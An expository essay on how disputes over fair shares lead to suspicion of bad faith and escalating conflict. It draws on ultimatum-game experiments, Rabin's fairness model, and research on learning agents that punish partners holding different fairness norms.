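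Bad faith becomes the more likely explanation once Ana estimates that fewer than 22.5% of sincere partners would favour equal shares. Ordinary projection wouldn't lower her estimate that far. Treating her own view as a sample of one, she had grounds to expect one person in three to disagree with her. If all of those people favour equal shares, the probability of bad faith is 0.40. To reach 0.82, she has to make the much stronger assumption in Ross and Ward's second tenet, that nearly every reasonable person who has seen the time sheet will agree with her.

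She can believe this and still expect a lot of disagreement, as the students in the Howard Beach study did. The calculation depends on how many people she thinks would sincerely disagree with her.

Ana may be suspicious because equal shares suit Ben, but the wage and motorcycle experiments showed that sincere people also tend to settle on the principle that suits them. Suppose that 24 of the 40 sincere partners who claim equal shares would favour them however many hours they had worked, and the other 16 favour them only because they worked less. Ben is then 41% likely to be sincere and unswayed by his hours, 28% likely to be sincere but biased, and 31% likely to be bluffing. If Ana thinks self-serving bias is common, she should expect more sincere partners to claim equal shares, so the claim is weaker evidence of bad faith.

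Catching Ben in an inconsistency wouldn't prove bad faith either. Suppose Ana finds out that he worked longer than his partner on an earlier job and asked for pay by the hour. That rules out the 24 partners who favour equal shares regardless of hours. If all the biased partners and all the bluffers would have done what Ben did, 16 biased partners and 18 bluffers remain, and the probability of bad faith is 0.53. People who have fooled themselves can be just as inconsistent as bluffers. A message in which Ben told a friend that Ana deserved more would be much better evidence of bad faith.

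The result also depends on how likely Ana thought bad faith was before Ben made his claim. If he has lied to her about money before, she might reasonably start at 50%. His claim would then raise the probability to 64%, even if she is right that half of sincere partners would say the same. This would be rational distrust in Kramer's sense.

None of the studies here measured how many sincere partners would claim equal shares in a case like this, so the calculation can't prove that Ana is wrong about Ben. It does show that her estimate of that number is the belief she most needs to check. She could ask people who know nothing of the quarrel to imagine having worked 40 hours while a partner worked 80, and see how many think an equal split is fair.

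### Hanlon's razor and the cost of charity

Hanlon's razor is the folk maxim that we should never attribute to malice what stupidity can adequately explain. Ballantyne and Ditto examine whether this is good advice, taking "malice" to include any moral defect, such as prejudice or unwarranted self-interest, and "stupidity" to include bad reasoning and lack of information. They accept that people in disputes are probably too quick to see malice. But they don't think it follows that the razor generally makes people's judgments more accurate, because some people do act from bad motives, some are both bad and foolish, and in many disputes one side isn't mistaken at all.

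Perhaps neither Ana nor Ben is mistaken. If Ana followed the razor, she would stop thinking that Ben is a crook and start thinking that he is a fool, and both judgments could be wrong. Ballantyne and Ditto suggest that this change might still help people get along, partly because it lets them feel both cleverer than their opponents and generous toward them. This is speculation, and they say that whether it works is an empirical question.

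The razor also depends on being able to think of an innocent explanation. Ballantyne and Ditto say that people are in a "method blind spot" when they can't see how someone else arrived at a belief. If Ana can't imagine how an honest person would get to 60, she may reject every innocent explanation she can think of and sincerely conclude that her counterpart is lying. Her 5% estimate has much the same problem.

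Being more generous about people in general won't fix that estimate. Suppose Ana follows the razor and halves her starting suspicion from 20% to 10%. If she still thinks only 5% of sincere partners would claim equal shares, the probability of bad faith is 0.67. To get it down to 0.31, she would have to start out believing that only about 2.4% of partners act in bad faith, a level of trust that makes anyone easy to cheat.

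A bluffer who knows that Ana will look for innocent explanations first can supply one by acting confused about the hours. Ballantyne and Ditto warn of this strategy with a cynical maxim: "Never admit to malice when stupidity will suffice."

Never suspecting bad faith is also dangerous, as a story Joe Biden told graduating students at Yale in 2015 illustrates. As a senator in the 1970s, Biden heard Jesse Helms argue against a bill for disabled people and concluded that Helms didn't care about them. The majority leader, Mike Mansfield, then told him that Helms and his wife had adopted a disabled 14-year-old boy. Mansfield advised Biden to question other people's judgment but never their motives. The advice suited Helms's case, but it would leave Biden defenceless against a colleague who really was malicious.

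A rule that makes people more trusting reduces false accusations but lets more bluffers through, and a rule that makes them more suspicious does the reverse. Ballantyne and Ditto conclude that people should try to get better at telling the two cases apart, and that the razor provides no method for doing so. They recommend talking to opponents about how they reached their views. Staying suspicious while waiting for more evidence has a drawback too. They cite Steven Fein and James Hilton, who found that people like someone less when they are merely considering the possibility of a hidden motive.

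How much Ana should trust Ben also depends on the stakes. Suppose she can only accept 60 or insist on 80. If Ben is bluffing, he will give in when she insists. If he is sincere, he won't sign and she will get nothing. Insisting is therefore worth 80 times the probability that he is bluffing, which is more than 60 only if that probability is above 0.75. The correct probability is 0.31, so insisting is worth about 25. Ana mistakenly puts it at 0.82, which makes insisting seem worth about 65, so she insists. Her error about sincere partners leaves her with about 35 less, on average, than she would get by accepting.

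The result would be different if they planned to do ten such projects together. Suppose Ana insists on 80 the first time. If Ben is sincere, he walks away from that project but comes back for the other nine, when Ana accepts 60, so she gets 540. If he is bluffing, he gives in every time and she gets 800. If she never insists, she gets 600 either way. Insisting is now better for her if the probability that he is bluffing is above 0.23, so she should insist at 0.31. She risks losing only one project to find out whether he would take advantage of her in all ten. But this assumes that a sincere Ben would forgive her for treating him as a bluffer.

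## How suspected motives lead to retaliation and escalation

Ana's plan of insisting on 80 once and accepting 60 afterwards works only if a sincere Ben forgives her, and he has some reason not to. As he sees it, she asked for money that wasn't hers and then treated him as a liar when he objected. He might refuse to work with her again, even though the next nine projects would pay him 60 each. Economists and psychologists have found that people's willingness to give up money to get back at someone depends a good deal on what they think of that person's motives.

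### Punishing motives as well as outcomes

Most of the economic evidence comes from the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money. The other, the responder, accepts or rejects the split, and if he rejects it, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept a penny, but many responders turn down low offers, giving up money to deny the proposer her share.

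People who reject a small offer in an ultimatum game might be objecting to the outcome (she gets more than I do) or to the motive (she is trying to take advantage of me). In *When social outcomes aren't fair*, Blount (1995) separated the two by having either a person or a random device set the offer. Responders accepted small offers more often when the device set them. The money was the same either way, so dislike of having less can't fully explain the rejections.

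This doesn't quite prove that motives matter. A random draw gives both players the same chance of coming out ahead, so responders may have accepted the uneven split because they thought the procedure was fair. In a 2005 study by Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels, people considered an uneven result from a fair lottery about as acceptable as a fair split.

Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, kept the offer the same and varied what else the proposer could have offered. The offer gave the proposer 8 and the responder 2. A proposer who picks it when she could have split the money equally has taken 3 more than an equal share, while one whose only alternative was to keep everything has been as generous as the rules allowed. Responders rejected the same offer at systematically different rates depending on the alternatives, but they also cared about the outcome. According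 to Falk and colleagues, models based only on intentions or only on payoffs failed to fit the data, while models that combined the two were consistent with it.

So people judge a motive partly by the options someone passed up. The economist Matthew Rabin had already built this into a theory in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics* (1993), which describes a game in which one player has no choice but to cooperate. In his model, the other player feels no goodwill towards her and takes advantage of her, because "you are not grateful to somebody who is simply doing what he must". Ben could have asked for 40, so Ana will treat his choice of 60 as evidence about him.

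The proposers in these ultimatum experiments didn't claim that their offers were fair, so responders could suspect them of greed but not of pretending to act on principle. People may well punish that pretence more harshly than open greed, but these experiments can't confirm it.

### One disagreement, two slights

Rabin measures how kind one player is to another with a fraction:

kindness = (what the other gets − the other's equitable payoff) / (the most the other could have got − the least the other could have got)

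A score of zero means the player is giving the other player exactly the equitable payoff. A negative score means the player is giving less than that, either by taking too much or by wasting money the other player could have had.

Suppose Ana offers Ben 40 and expects him to accept whatever she offers. She could have given him anything from 0 to 120, so the bottom of the fraction is 120. For the equitable payoff, Rabin uses the midpoint between the most and the least that Ben could get without any money going to waste, which is 60. This happens to be Ben's own ideal. Rabin calls his measure "purposely simplistic" and shows that his results also hold under other rules for sharing a gain, but he assumes that both players have the same rule in mind and apply it to each other in the same way. (He reports that most of the results survive when players have different kindness functions, which he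 worked out in an earlier paper.)

Ana and Ben have different rules in mind, so the following table replaces the shared equitable payoff in Rabin's function with each party's own fairness ideal.

| | Scored by Ben's ideal (60 each) | Scored by Ana's ideal (80 for her, 40 for him) |
|---|---|---|
| Ana offers Ben 40 | (40 − 60)/120 = −1/6 | (40 − 40)/120 = 0 |
| Ben offers Ana 60 | (60 − 60)/120 = 0 | (60 − 80)/120 = −1/6 |

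Ana and Ben have each made an offer that scores zero by their own standard and received one that scores −1/6. Each thinks they behaved correctly and the other slighted them for no reason.

Rabin's model also predicts how a player reacts to a slight. A player's utility is their material payoff plus *f* × (1 + *g*), where *f* is how kind the other player seems to be and *g* is how kind the player is in return. When *f* is negative, being less kind in return increases utility. If Ben rejects the 40, Ana loses her 80, which is all he can take from her at that point, so his kindness score drops by a full point. Because *f* is −1/6, that drop raises his utility by 1/6. He will therefore reject the offer if 40 units of money are worth less to him than 1/6. If he scored her offer by her standard, he would see no slight and would take the 40 whatever the stakes.

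Rabin doesn't fix the units in his model, so nobody can say whether 1/6 is a lot of money. He describes his results for particular examples as only qualitative, but the model does imply that people take less revenge as the stakes rise. He expects most people to reject 10 cents out of a dollar and the vast majority to accept $1 million out of $10 million, though he notes that the experiment would be hard to finance. If he is right, people would retaliate less often over larger sums than they do in small laboratory games. But he also gives the example of a union that stays on strike longer than benefits it because it wants to punish the firm for being unfair.

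Rabin's players share a standard of fairness, so they must know when they are giving less than the equitable payoff. If Ben judges Ana's offer by his own standard of 60 and assumes, as in Ross and Ward's second tenet, that she accepts it too, he will conclude that she is knowingly shortchanging him. If he asks what Ana believes she is giving him, her offer scores 0 for kindness, and he has no reason to retaliate even though he disagrees with her about what is fair.

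Hostility can also sustain itself. In another of Rabin's examples, one member of a couple prefers the opera and the other prefers boxing, but both would rather go together than alone. Going together is worth 2*X* to the one who gets their choice and *X* to the other, and going separately is worth nothing to either. Suppose each expects the other to insist. Each then thinks that the other is giving up a decent evening just to spoil theirs, which Rabin's model gives a kindness score of −1. Giving in would be worth *X* − 1 and insisting is worth 0, so if *X* is below 1 they both insist. Both are right about the other, because each really is hurting the other at their own expense. But at the same stakes they could just as well have settled into going out together, if each had expected the other to come along. Rabin proves that no game guarantees that the players will end with good feelings toward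 each other.

### Perceived bias and the conflict spiral

In Rabin's model, players retaliate when they think someone is treating them badly. In *When disagreement gets ugly*, Kennedy and Pronin tested whether people become more combative when they merely think the other side is biased. The descriptions of individual studies here follow Psychology in Action's *Biased About Biases*.

First, participants read a university president's explanation of her position on affirmative action. The more they disagreed with her, the more biased they thought she was. The researchers also varied how extreme her position was, but this made no significant difference, so participants seem to have judged her bias by how far her position was from their own.

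Kennedy and Pronin also report that people who disagreed more were more combative, and that their perception of bias statistically accounted for this link. This mediation analysis is weak evidence about causes, because the same correlations could arise in other ways. A person who already wants a fight may call her opponent biased to justify it, or she may dislike him and therefore both think him biased and want to attack him.

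Kennedy and Pronin asked participants to imagine dealing with a US senator who opposed them on a policy they cared about. To vary how biased he seemed, they provided a psychological profile that described him as either prone to biased judgment or relatively objective. Participants who read that he was biased were more inclined to compete with him, for example by attacking his credibility, and less inclined to cooperate, for example by listening carefully to each of his points. Nearly all participants still preferred cooperation overall. The experiment shows that perceived bias can make people more combative, but not how much of the hostility in an ordinary disagreement comes from it, because people outside the laboratory aren't given a profile of their opponent.

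Whether attacking the senator's credibility counts as retaliation is also debatable. Psychology in Action suggests that people may see reasoning with a very biased opponent as a waste of effort and expect intimidation to work better. On this reading, they attack him as a tactic rather than as punishment. If Ana is only being tactical, she will probably stop once she sees that pressure doesn't work, but if she is angry, she may continue even if it leaves her worse off.

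The last experiments examined how the other side responds. Participants viewed an opponent who used competitive methods as more biased and less reasonable than one who cooperated. They were also less hopeful of a peaceful solution and more inclined to respond aggressively. Seeing an opponent as biased can therefore start a cycle in which each side's aggression leads the other to see bias and retaliate.

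The label "spiral" also implies that the quarrel gets worse each time round. Whether it does depends on how strong each response is. If each hostile act provokes one that is half as hostile, the quarrel dies down, and all the acts together amount to only twice the first (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2). If each act provokes one that is 10% more hostile, the eighth is about twice as bad as the first. Kennedy and Pronin tested the links in separate studies, and the direction of each effect fits either pattern. Researchers would have to follow the same two people through several rounds to tell which pattern occurs.

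The participants' judgments were also about bias rather than bad faith. Ana would probably be angrier if she thought Ben was lying, but none of these studies compared the two.

Feeling right may itself make people more combative. In four studies, Rios, DeMarree and Statzer distinguished between being certain that an attitude is the correct one to have and being clear about what one's attitude is. People who thought their attitude was correct sent more competitive messages to a supposed partner who held the opposite opinion, and they became more competitive when the researchers made them feel more correct. Clarity had no such effect. A person can therefore be clear that she prefers proportional shares without being more combative, unless she also thinks that everyone ought to prefer them.

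### How a refusal confirms the suspicion

Economists usually attribute impasse to missing information. Bargainers don't know how little the other side would accept, so they use costly delay to prove that they can hold out. Babcock and Loewenstein point out that this explanation is hard to test because good measures of uncertainty are rare, and that experiments generally haven't given strong support to specific models based on it. They argue that bargainers care about each other's motives as well as the terms on offer. Someone who believes that her idea of fairness is impartial and that the other side shares it will see hard bargaining as an attempt to exploit her, when the other side may just want what it thinks is fair.

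This argument fits the ultimatum experiments. The strike and motorcycle studies measured what people thought was fair and whether they settled, so those studies can't show that suspicion prevented a settlement. But the argument suggests how Ana could grow more certain of Ben's bad faith without learning anything that ought to convince her.

Ana's estimate of the probability that Ben was acting in bad faith stood at 0.82, or 18 bluffers to 4 sincere partners. She now holds back the last files and demands 80, and Ben refuses. Suppose she thinks a partner in bad faith is four times as likely to refuse as a sincere one, say 80% against 20%. She might think this because she has explained the time sheet to Ben twice and expects an honest person to have agreed by now. The partners who refuse would then be 14.4 bluffers and 0.8 sincere partners, so her estimate rises to 14.4/15.2, or 0.95.

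But a sincere Ben would have good reason to refuse, because he believes he is owed 60 and his partner has just withheld the files to pressure him. If 80% of sincere partners would also refuse in his position, the refusal is no evidence about his sincerity, and Ana's estimate should stay at 0.82.

Ben's refusal could even lower Ana's estimate of the probability that he is bluffing. When she was deciding whether to insist, the calculation assumed that a bluffer would give in, since he wants the money and doesn't care about the principle. If bluffers are less likely to refuse than sincere partners, the refusal is evidence that Ben is sincere. The table shows how her estimate would change under each assumption, starting from her own 0.82 and from the correct 0.31.

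| How likely each type is to refuse | Starting from 0.82 | Starting from 0.31 |
|---|---|---|
| Bluffers four times as likely | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Both equally likely | 0.82 | 0.31 |
| Sincere partners four times as likely | 0.53 | 0.10 |

Ben acts the same way in every row. If Ana assumes that only a crook would hold out against her, she becomes nearly certain that he is one, and even someone who started with a 0.31 probability that he was a crook would come to think he probably was.

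She can make this worse by counting the same evidence twice. If Ben refuses again the next day and she multiplies by four again, she reaches 0.99. But a sincere man who refused on Monday will almost certainly refuse on Tuesday for the same reason, so his second refusal adds almost no evidence of bad faith. Even a week of daily refusals by email is closer to one observation than to seven.

Ben is drawing a similar inference about Ana's motives. His evidence looks stronger than hers, because withholding the files harms him, while his refusal only denies her what she asked for. But Ana might also withhold the files if she sincerely felt cheated. If Ben assumes that only a bully would do that, he will make the same mistake about her.

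### Impasse without an accusation

Talks can also break down when neither side suspects the other's motives. Kohnz (2006) models this in *Self-Serving Biases in Bargaining*. She starts from Fehr and Schmidt's (1999) theory, in which people dislike a division that departs from a fair reference point. Fehr and Schmidt took that point to be an equal split. Kohnz allows the two players to have different reference points when they have different outside options, meaning what each would get if the talks failed. Outside options play the same role in her model as hours do in Ana and Ben's dispute.

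Kohnz separates bias from naivety, which people usually lump together as self-serving bias. A player is biased if her own idea of a fair split gives her more than the other player's idea would. By this definition, Ana and Ben are both biased. Kohnz compares the two players with each other because she sees no objective standard. A biased player is also naive if she believes that the other player shares her idea of a fair split.

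A hypothetical example shows why the difference matters. A proposer and a responder are splitting 100. If they fail to agree, the proposer gets nothing and the responder gets 40. She thinks an equal split is fair. He thinks he should get his 40 first and then half of the remaining 60, which would give him 70 and her 30. Each feels half a unit worse off for every unit by which the gap between their shares is less favourable than they think is fair, but neither minds a gap that is more favourable.

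If the responder agreed that equal shares were fair, he would accept 45. He would be 10 behind, which would bother him as much as losing 5, so he would be exactly as well off as with his 40. A naive proposer therefore offers 45. But he thinks he should be 40 ahead, so he won't accept less than 55. An offer of 55 would put him only 10 ahead, which would bother him as much as losing 15. He rejects the 45, and she gets nothing. She would have preferred to give him any amount up to 85, so any offer between 55 and 85 would have suited both. Had she known his standard, she would have offered 55, and he would have accepted.

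Kohnz proves that this holds generally in her model. When the proposer knows how strongly the responder feels about unfairness, bias prevents a deal only if the proposer is also unaware that the two of them have different standards. Babcock and Loewenstein had suggested that self-serving bias could leave no agreement that both sides prefer to walking away, but that can't happen in Kohnz's ultimatum game. Her result depends on the assumption that players resent an unfair gap just as much after talks fail. She acknowledges that without it, a proposer might refuse to offer what the responder needs.

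Nobody in this model has an opinion about anyone's motives, so it is a rival to the explanation based on accusations. But both processes can occur in the same dispute, one after the other. A naive proposer expects the responder to accept 45, and when he doesn't, she has to explain why. If she still doesn't realise that he has a different standard, she may well conclude that he is greedy or spiteful. The accusation would then result from the failed offer, even if it later helps to prevent a second one.

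The evidence for the model is suggestive at best. Kohnz cites an ultimatum experiment by Knez and Camerer in which players had unequal outside options. Responders rejected 45–48% of offers, compared with around 20% in ordinary ultimatum games. That fits her prediction, but responders with an outside option also lose less money by rejecting an offer. She replies that rejection rates are similarly high in experiments where only one player has an outside option. But those experiments also combine inequality with an outside option, so they can't separate the two explanations. Comparing equal outside options with unequal ones would be more useful.

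She discusses another experiment by Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, in which the proposer could offer only two divisions of 20. One gave the proposer 8 and the responder 12, and the other gave them 5 and 15. A responder who refused got 10, and the proposer got nothing. Of the responders, 24% rejected the 8/12 split, although it gave them more than the proposer and more than they got by refusing, while only 4% rejected the 5/15 split. The experimenters reasoned that nobody could find 8/12 unfair to the responder, so they attributed the rejections to spite, a wish to increase the difference in payoffs. Kohnz points out that a responder might think he should get his 10 first and then half of the other 10. That makes 15, which is what the second split gave him, and by this standard 8/12 gives him 3 too little. She leaves open which explanation is right. It is a little worrying that even professional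 students of fairness, with no money at stake, judged an offer fair and concluded that those who refused it were spiteful.

People may also escalate just because they can't stand being behind. For *Prospect Theory, Fairness, and the Escalation of Conflict at Negotiation Impasse*, Miettinen, Ropponen and Sääskilahti (2019) had 316 students in Jena bargain in pairs over 200 units of money. If a pair failed to agree, one of them became the underdog. She could give in, which left her with 10 and her opponent with 200, or escalate, which cost them both money but gave her a chance to win 80 of the 200.

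When escalation was cheap and the underdog had a 70% chance of winning, escalating earned her 56 on average, so even a selfish underdog should have tried it. In two other versions, it earned her only 8 on average, less than the 10 she got by giving in. In one, her chance was still 70% but escalation cost each side 58, while in the other, it cost only 10 but her chance was 10%. Underdogs escalated more in the high-cost version, and when a real lottery decided its outcome, more of them escalated than gave in.

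Some pairs played for the lottery's average payoffs instead of the lottery itself. These underdogs escalated more often when the outcome was a gamble, although people who dislike risk should escalate more readily when it is certain. Miettinen and colleagues think that being behind feels like a loss. People facing a loss often gamble to escape it, because each further unit lost hurts less than the one before.

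The payoffs suggest another explanation. In both unprofitable versions, escalating lowered the underdog's payoff by 2 on average. It also lowered her opponent's payoff from 200 to 86 in the expensive version, but only to 182 in the version with poor odds. An underdog who hated inequality would therefore prefer to escalate in the expensive version, but so would one who just wanted to hurt her opponent.

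Each underdog chose whether to escalate before seeing her opponent's offer in that round, and she met each opponent only once. So if she did want to hurt him, she wasn't reacting to anything he had done, though she may have been angry about earlier rounds or guessed that he would be stingy. People will therefore escalate at a cost to themselves even when they have no particular act to blame the other person for. This design can't show how much more they would have escalated if they had such an act to blame him for. Pairs settled most often when escalation was expensive, apparently because the threat of a fight made both sides more careful about pushing for an advantage.

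Ben's refusal of 40 could have any of these causes, and Ana can't tell which from the refusal alone. If she has misjudged how much he needs, a better offer will be enough. If he won't accept ending up 40 behind her, he would also reject the same split from a random draw. But if he would accept 40 from a random draw and refuses it only from her, he is reacting to what he thinks her motives are, and she may have to change his mind about them before he will sign.

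## How learning agents mistake a different fairness norm for defection

In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) trained simple software agents, and some of them punished partners for following a different but equally defensible idea of fairness. The agents had no anger and no opinion about their partners' motives, so retaliation over fairness doesn't require either.

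Stastny and colleagues had in mind two companies that each train an agent to negotiate for them and deploy it without first agreeing on a principle. The agents may then follow different impartial rules for choosing among outcomes that would benefit both, which the researchers call a normative disagreement.

### How impartial rules come apart

A welfare function is a formula that ranks joint outcomes. It is impartial if swapping the players' names doesn't change the ranking. Stastny and colleagues use a small game to show how impartial functions can rank the same outcomes differently. Two players each choose B or S (Bach or Stravinsky). If both choose B, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose S, they get 2 each. If they choose differently, they get nothing.

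| | First player | Second player | Sum | Smaller payoff | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose B | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Both choose S | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| A fair coin decides (average) | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

The utilitarian function is the sum of the payoffs and is highest for B. The egalitarian function is the smaller payoff and is highest for S. The Nash function is the product of the average payoffs and is highest when a fair coin decides between B and S. If the coin lands on B with probability *p*, the average payoffs are 2 + 2*p* and 2 − *p*. Their product is 4 + 2*p* − 2*p*², which is highest when *p* is one half.

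A player who holds out for S or B is therefore not cheating. But fairness can't justify every demand. If the choice were between payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11), the second player would get 1 more from the second outcome, but it has a lower total, a lower minimum and a wider gap, and no impartial function would choose it. Disagreement also disappears in symmetric games, such as one with payoffs of (3, 2) and (2, 3), where a fair coin flip satisfies every impartial function, provided both players can see the result.

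Baumann (2022) similarly argues in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, a thesis at University College London, that one agent may see an outcome as fair while another sees it as exploitation, even when everyone's payoffs are completely transparent. He gives the example of one side using the Nash rule and the other using the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, which gives each player the same fraction of the most it could get. In the game above, the two rules agree, since the coin gives each player three-quarters of its maximum. They give different results if two agents divide 100 and one of them has no use for more than 50. The Nash rule then gives them 50 each, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives each two-thirds of its maximum, or about 67 and 33.

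Better learning algorithms won't settle which rule to use, because choosing among such rules is "choosing an axiom, not an optimiser" (*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, 2026).

### What the agents count as defection

Stastny and colleagues define a norm by the policies that comply with it, a rule for judging whether the other player has deviated, and a policy for punishing deviation. A policy determines what an agent does given what it has seen so far. The definition doesn't refer to beliefs or intentions. In the repeated B and S game, for example, one norm is to always play B and to keep playing B if the partner plays S.

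Many of their agents used a version of approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), which comes from *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017). Ordinary tit-for-tat cooperates first, then copies its partner's last move. This is easy in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where one of the two moves is labelled "cooperate". In a more complicated game, no single move counts as cooperation, so the agent has to learn what a cooperative player would do.

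An amTFT agent first trains with another agent under two reward schemes. Rewarding both agents with the sum of their payoffs produces a cooperative policy, and rewarding each with only its own payoff produces a selfish one. When the agent later meets a stranger, it starts with the cooperative policy. After each of the stranger's moves, it estimates how much more the stranger gained than it would have from the move the cooperative policy prescribes. Lerer and Peysakhovich call this gain the debit. Once the total of the debits passes a threshold, the agent switches to the selfish policy for long enough to lower the stranger's payoff by more than a set multiple of that total. It then returns to cooperating and resets the total to zero.

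Suppose the threshold is 3, the multiple is 2 and the stranger gains 1 from each forbidden move. The fourth such move brings its total gain to 4, and the punishment must then make the stranger lose more than 8.

This rule is fairly tolerant because it depends on what the partner gains rather than on whether its moves match. Lerer and Peysakhovich tested it in a game called Coins, in which two players collect coins on a five-by-five board. Each coin is worth 1 point to whoever takes it, but if a player takes a coin of the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Pairs of amTFT agents earned an average of 63 points each, while pairs of agents that turned permanently selfish after any unexpected move by a partner earned 2.

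An amTFT agent counts only one outcome as cooperative, though it accepts unfamiliar ways of reaching it. Lerer and Peysakhovich defined cooperation as maximising the sum of payoffs, which they thought natural for the symmetric games they studied. They left open how agents should split the gains in other games, and said that a designer could train the cooperative policy on a different objective. Stastny and colleagues did this, building agents that could use any welfare function as their standard of cooperation. Their agents also punished more harshly, by minimising the partner's reward instead of playing selfishly.

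### Failing to coordinate and punishing a partner

Stastny and colleagues compared how their agents performed in self-play, where an agent plays with the partner it trained with, and in cross-play, where it plays with an agent from a separate training run. Agents can fail in cross-play even when their interests coincide because, as *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) explains, self-play often produces arbitrary conventions that only work among agents trained together. Stastny and colleagues therefore looked separately at cross-play between agents with the same welfare function and between agents with different ones.

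Some of the agents maximised the sum of payoffs. Others used an inequity-averse function, which subtracts a penalty, β, from that sum for each unit of inequality. In a single round of the B and S game, this function gives the (4, 1) outcome a score of 5 − 3β and the (2, 2) outcome a score of 4, so the equal outcome scores higher if β is above one third. To avoid favouring either function, the researchers evaluated each pair of agents by whichever one gave it the higher score. A pair got 1 if it did as well as possible by either standard and 0 if cooperation failed completely.

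In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Coins, separately trained agents typically cooperated. In the two asymmetric games, the B and S game and a modified version of Coins, they did slightly worse in cross-play if they had the same welfare function and much worse if they had different ones. The agents with different functions failed for one reason in the B and S game and for another in the modified Coins.

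In the B and S game, one agent keeps playing B and the other keeps playing S, so both get nothing. Suppose the first agent's norm is to maximise the sum of their payoffs. Under that norm, its partner should have played B and received 1, but the partner played S and received 0, so the first agent records a debit of −1. Under the partner's norm, the first agent should have played S and received 2, so the partner records a debit of −2. Since each agent loses by deviating from the other's norm, neither total ever reaches the threshold, and neither agent counts the other as a defector. Over 20 rounds they earn nothing, though they could have earned 80 and 20 under the first norm or 40 each under the second. This resembles the impasse in Kohnz's model, where nobody suspects anyone either.

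Agents do punish their partners in the modified Coin Game. Two coins appear on the board at once. The players can collect the Cooperation coin only by moving onto it together, while only the player of the same colour can collect the Disagreement coin. The players maximise their combined payoff by always taking the Cooperation coin, but one of them benefits more from this than the other. A function that penalises inequality therefore lets the player who benefits less take a Disagreement coin now and then. An agent that maximises the combined payoff doesn't allow for this. Its partner has gained by taking the coin, so the debit rises. In the experiments, these agents classed some of their partners' impartial play as defection and punished it.

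The scores of mixed pairs depended heavily on which player held which norm. They scored 0.12 with the norms assigned one way and 0.92 with them reversed. Pairs in which both players maximised the sum scored 0.82, and pairs in which both used the inequity-averse function scored 0.95. The mixed scores probably differed because only the player who gets less from the Cooperation coins has any use for the exception. If that player maximises the sum, it never takes the extra coin, so its partner has nothing to punish.

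Ana and Ben would also get along if they swapped principles. She would ask for 60 and he for 40, leaving 20 unclaimed. They clash because each holds the principle that gives them more.

Errors in estimating the debit could also have caused punishment. In the original amTFT, an agent can estimate the debit by simulating how the game would continue. Stastny and colleagues found that long simulations made the estimates noisy and led agents to detect defection where there was none, so they compared only the immediate rewards. This removed one source of false positives. The high scores of pairs with the same norm also suggest that the clash of norms caused most of the drop in scores for pairs with different norms.

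The experiments give less evidence of how often separately trained agents would learn different norms. The researchers also tested LOLA, an algorithm in which each agent considers how its behaviour will affect what the other learns. These agents were not given a welfare function, but in the B and S game different training runs settled on different outcomes, and agents from different runs failed to coordinate. In the modified Coin Game, LOLA mostly produced egalitarian agents. The researchers labelled those slightly closer to the highest total payoff "utilitarian", and pairing agents from the two groups did little extra harm. They also discarded some amTFT runs of the B and S game in which agents trained to maximise the sum of payoffs had learned the equal outcome instead.

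### Checking for a different norm first

Stastny and colleagues think agents should treat normative disagreement differently from defection. They call a policy norm-adaptive if it can follow different norms depending on what has happened so far, and they built a simple example by giving amTFT a set of welfare functions instead of one. The agent starts with one function from the set and checks for normative disagreement before it checks for defection. If it detects that its partner is following another function, it draws again from the set. It punishes only if it detects defection.

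Suppose two such agents in the B and S game each pick one of the two norms at random and pick again after every failed round. They have an even chance of matching each time, so on average they lose one round before they coordinate. In the experiments, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets had no welfare function in common.

Letting an agent switch norms also helped in the modified Coin Game, especially when that agent would otherwise have punished. The mixed pair's score rose from 0.12 to 0.91 when the sum-maximising agent could switch, and to 0.69 when its inequity-averse partner could switch instead.

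These agents could recognise only the welfare functions the researchers had listed, and they followed a hand-written procedure for switching between them. They also knew each other's rewards exactly. Real negotiators usually don't, and they have reasons to misrepresent their own. An agent that misjudged its partner's rewards could mistake an impartial demand for a greedy one, or the reverse.

### What flexibility costs

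A flexible agent that meets a rigid one ends up following the rigid agent's norm. This table gives the average payoffs in the B and S game once the agents have settled down. It assumes that two flexible agents are equally likely to end up at either outcome and that a rigid agent sticks to the norm that favors it.

| | Second player flexible | Second player insists on S |
|---|---|---|
| First player flexible | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
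| First player insists on B | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each company would prefer to deploy a rigid agent if the other's is flexible, and a flexible agent if the other's is rigid. If neither knows what the other will do, the game has an equilibrium in which each chooses a rigid agent one time in three, so one time in nine both agents are rigid and the companies get nothing. Stastny and colleagues say that replacing a rigid agent with a flexible one leaves neither side worse off. In this game, that is true if the other company's agent is rigid, but if it is flexible, the company that switches loses 1.

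*Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) reports a similar result from simulations of a related game, though without fairness norms. Agents that had no reason to change their behaviour when they received nothing got their preferred outcome against every learning agent, because the learners adapted.

Stastny and colleagues argue that no design can completely remove this tradeoff between robustness and exploitability. Suppose each player follows the norm that suits it, and each norm is an equilibrium, meaning that neither player could gain by abandoning it alone. In the B and S game, the first player then can't average more than 2, which is what it earns when both follow the S norm. If its B policy earned more against a partner following the S norm, it would gain by abandoning that norm, so the S norm wouldn't be an equilibrium. By the same argument, the second player can't average more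 than 1. An agent that does better than this against other norms is no longer playing an equilibrium strategy, so someone can exploit it.

Agents can also do much worse than this limit. Suppose each follows its own norm until the other breaks it once, then holds the other to the lowest payoff it can from then on. Eventually the norms prescribe different moves and one agent starts punishing. Its punishment breaks the other's norm, so the other punishes it too, and they continue forever. Stastny and colleagues prove that such policies exist in certain repeated games, though not that agents would learn them. The result looks much like Kennedy and Pronin's conflict spiral, but neither agent perceives any bias.

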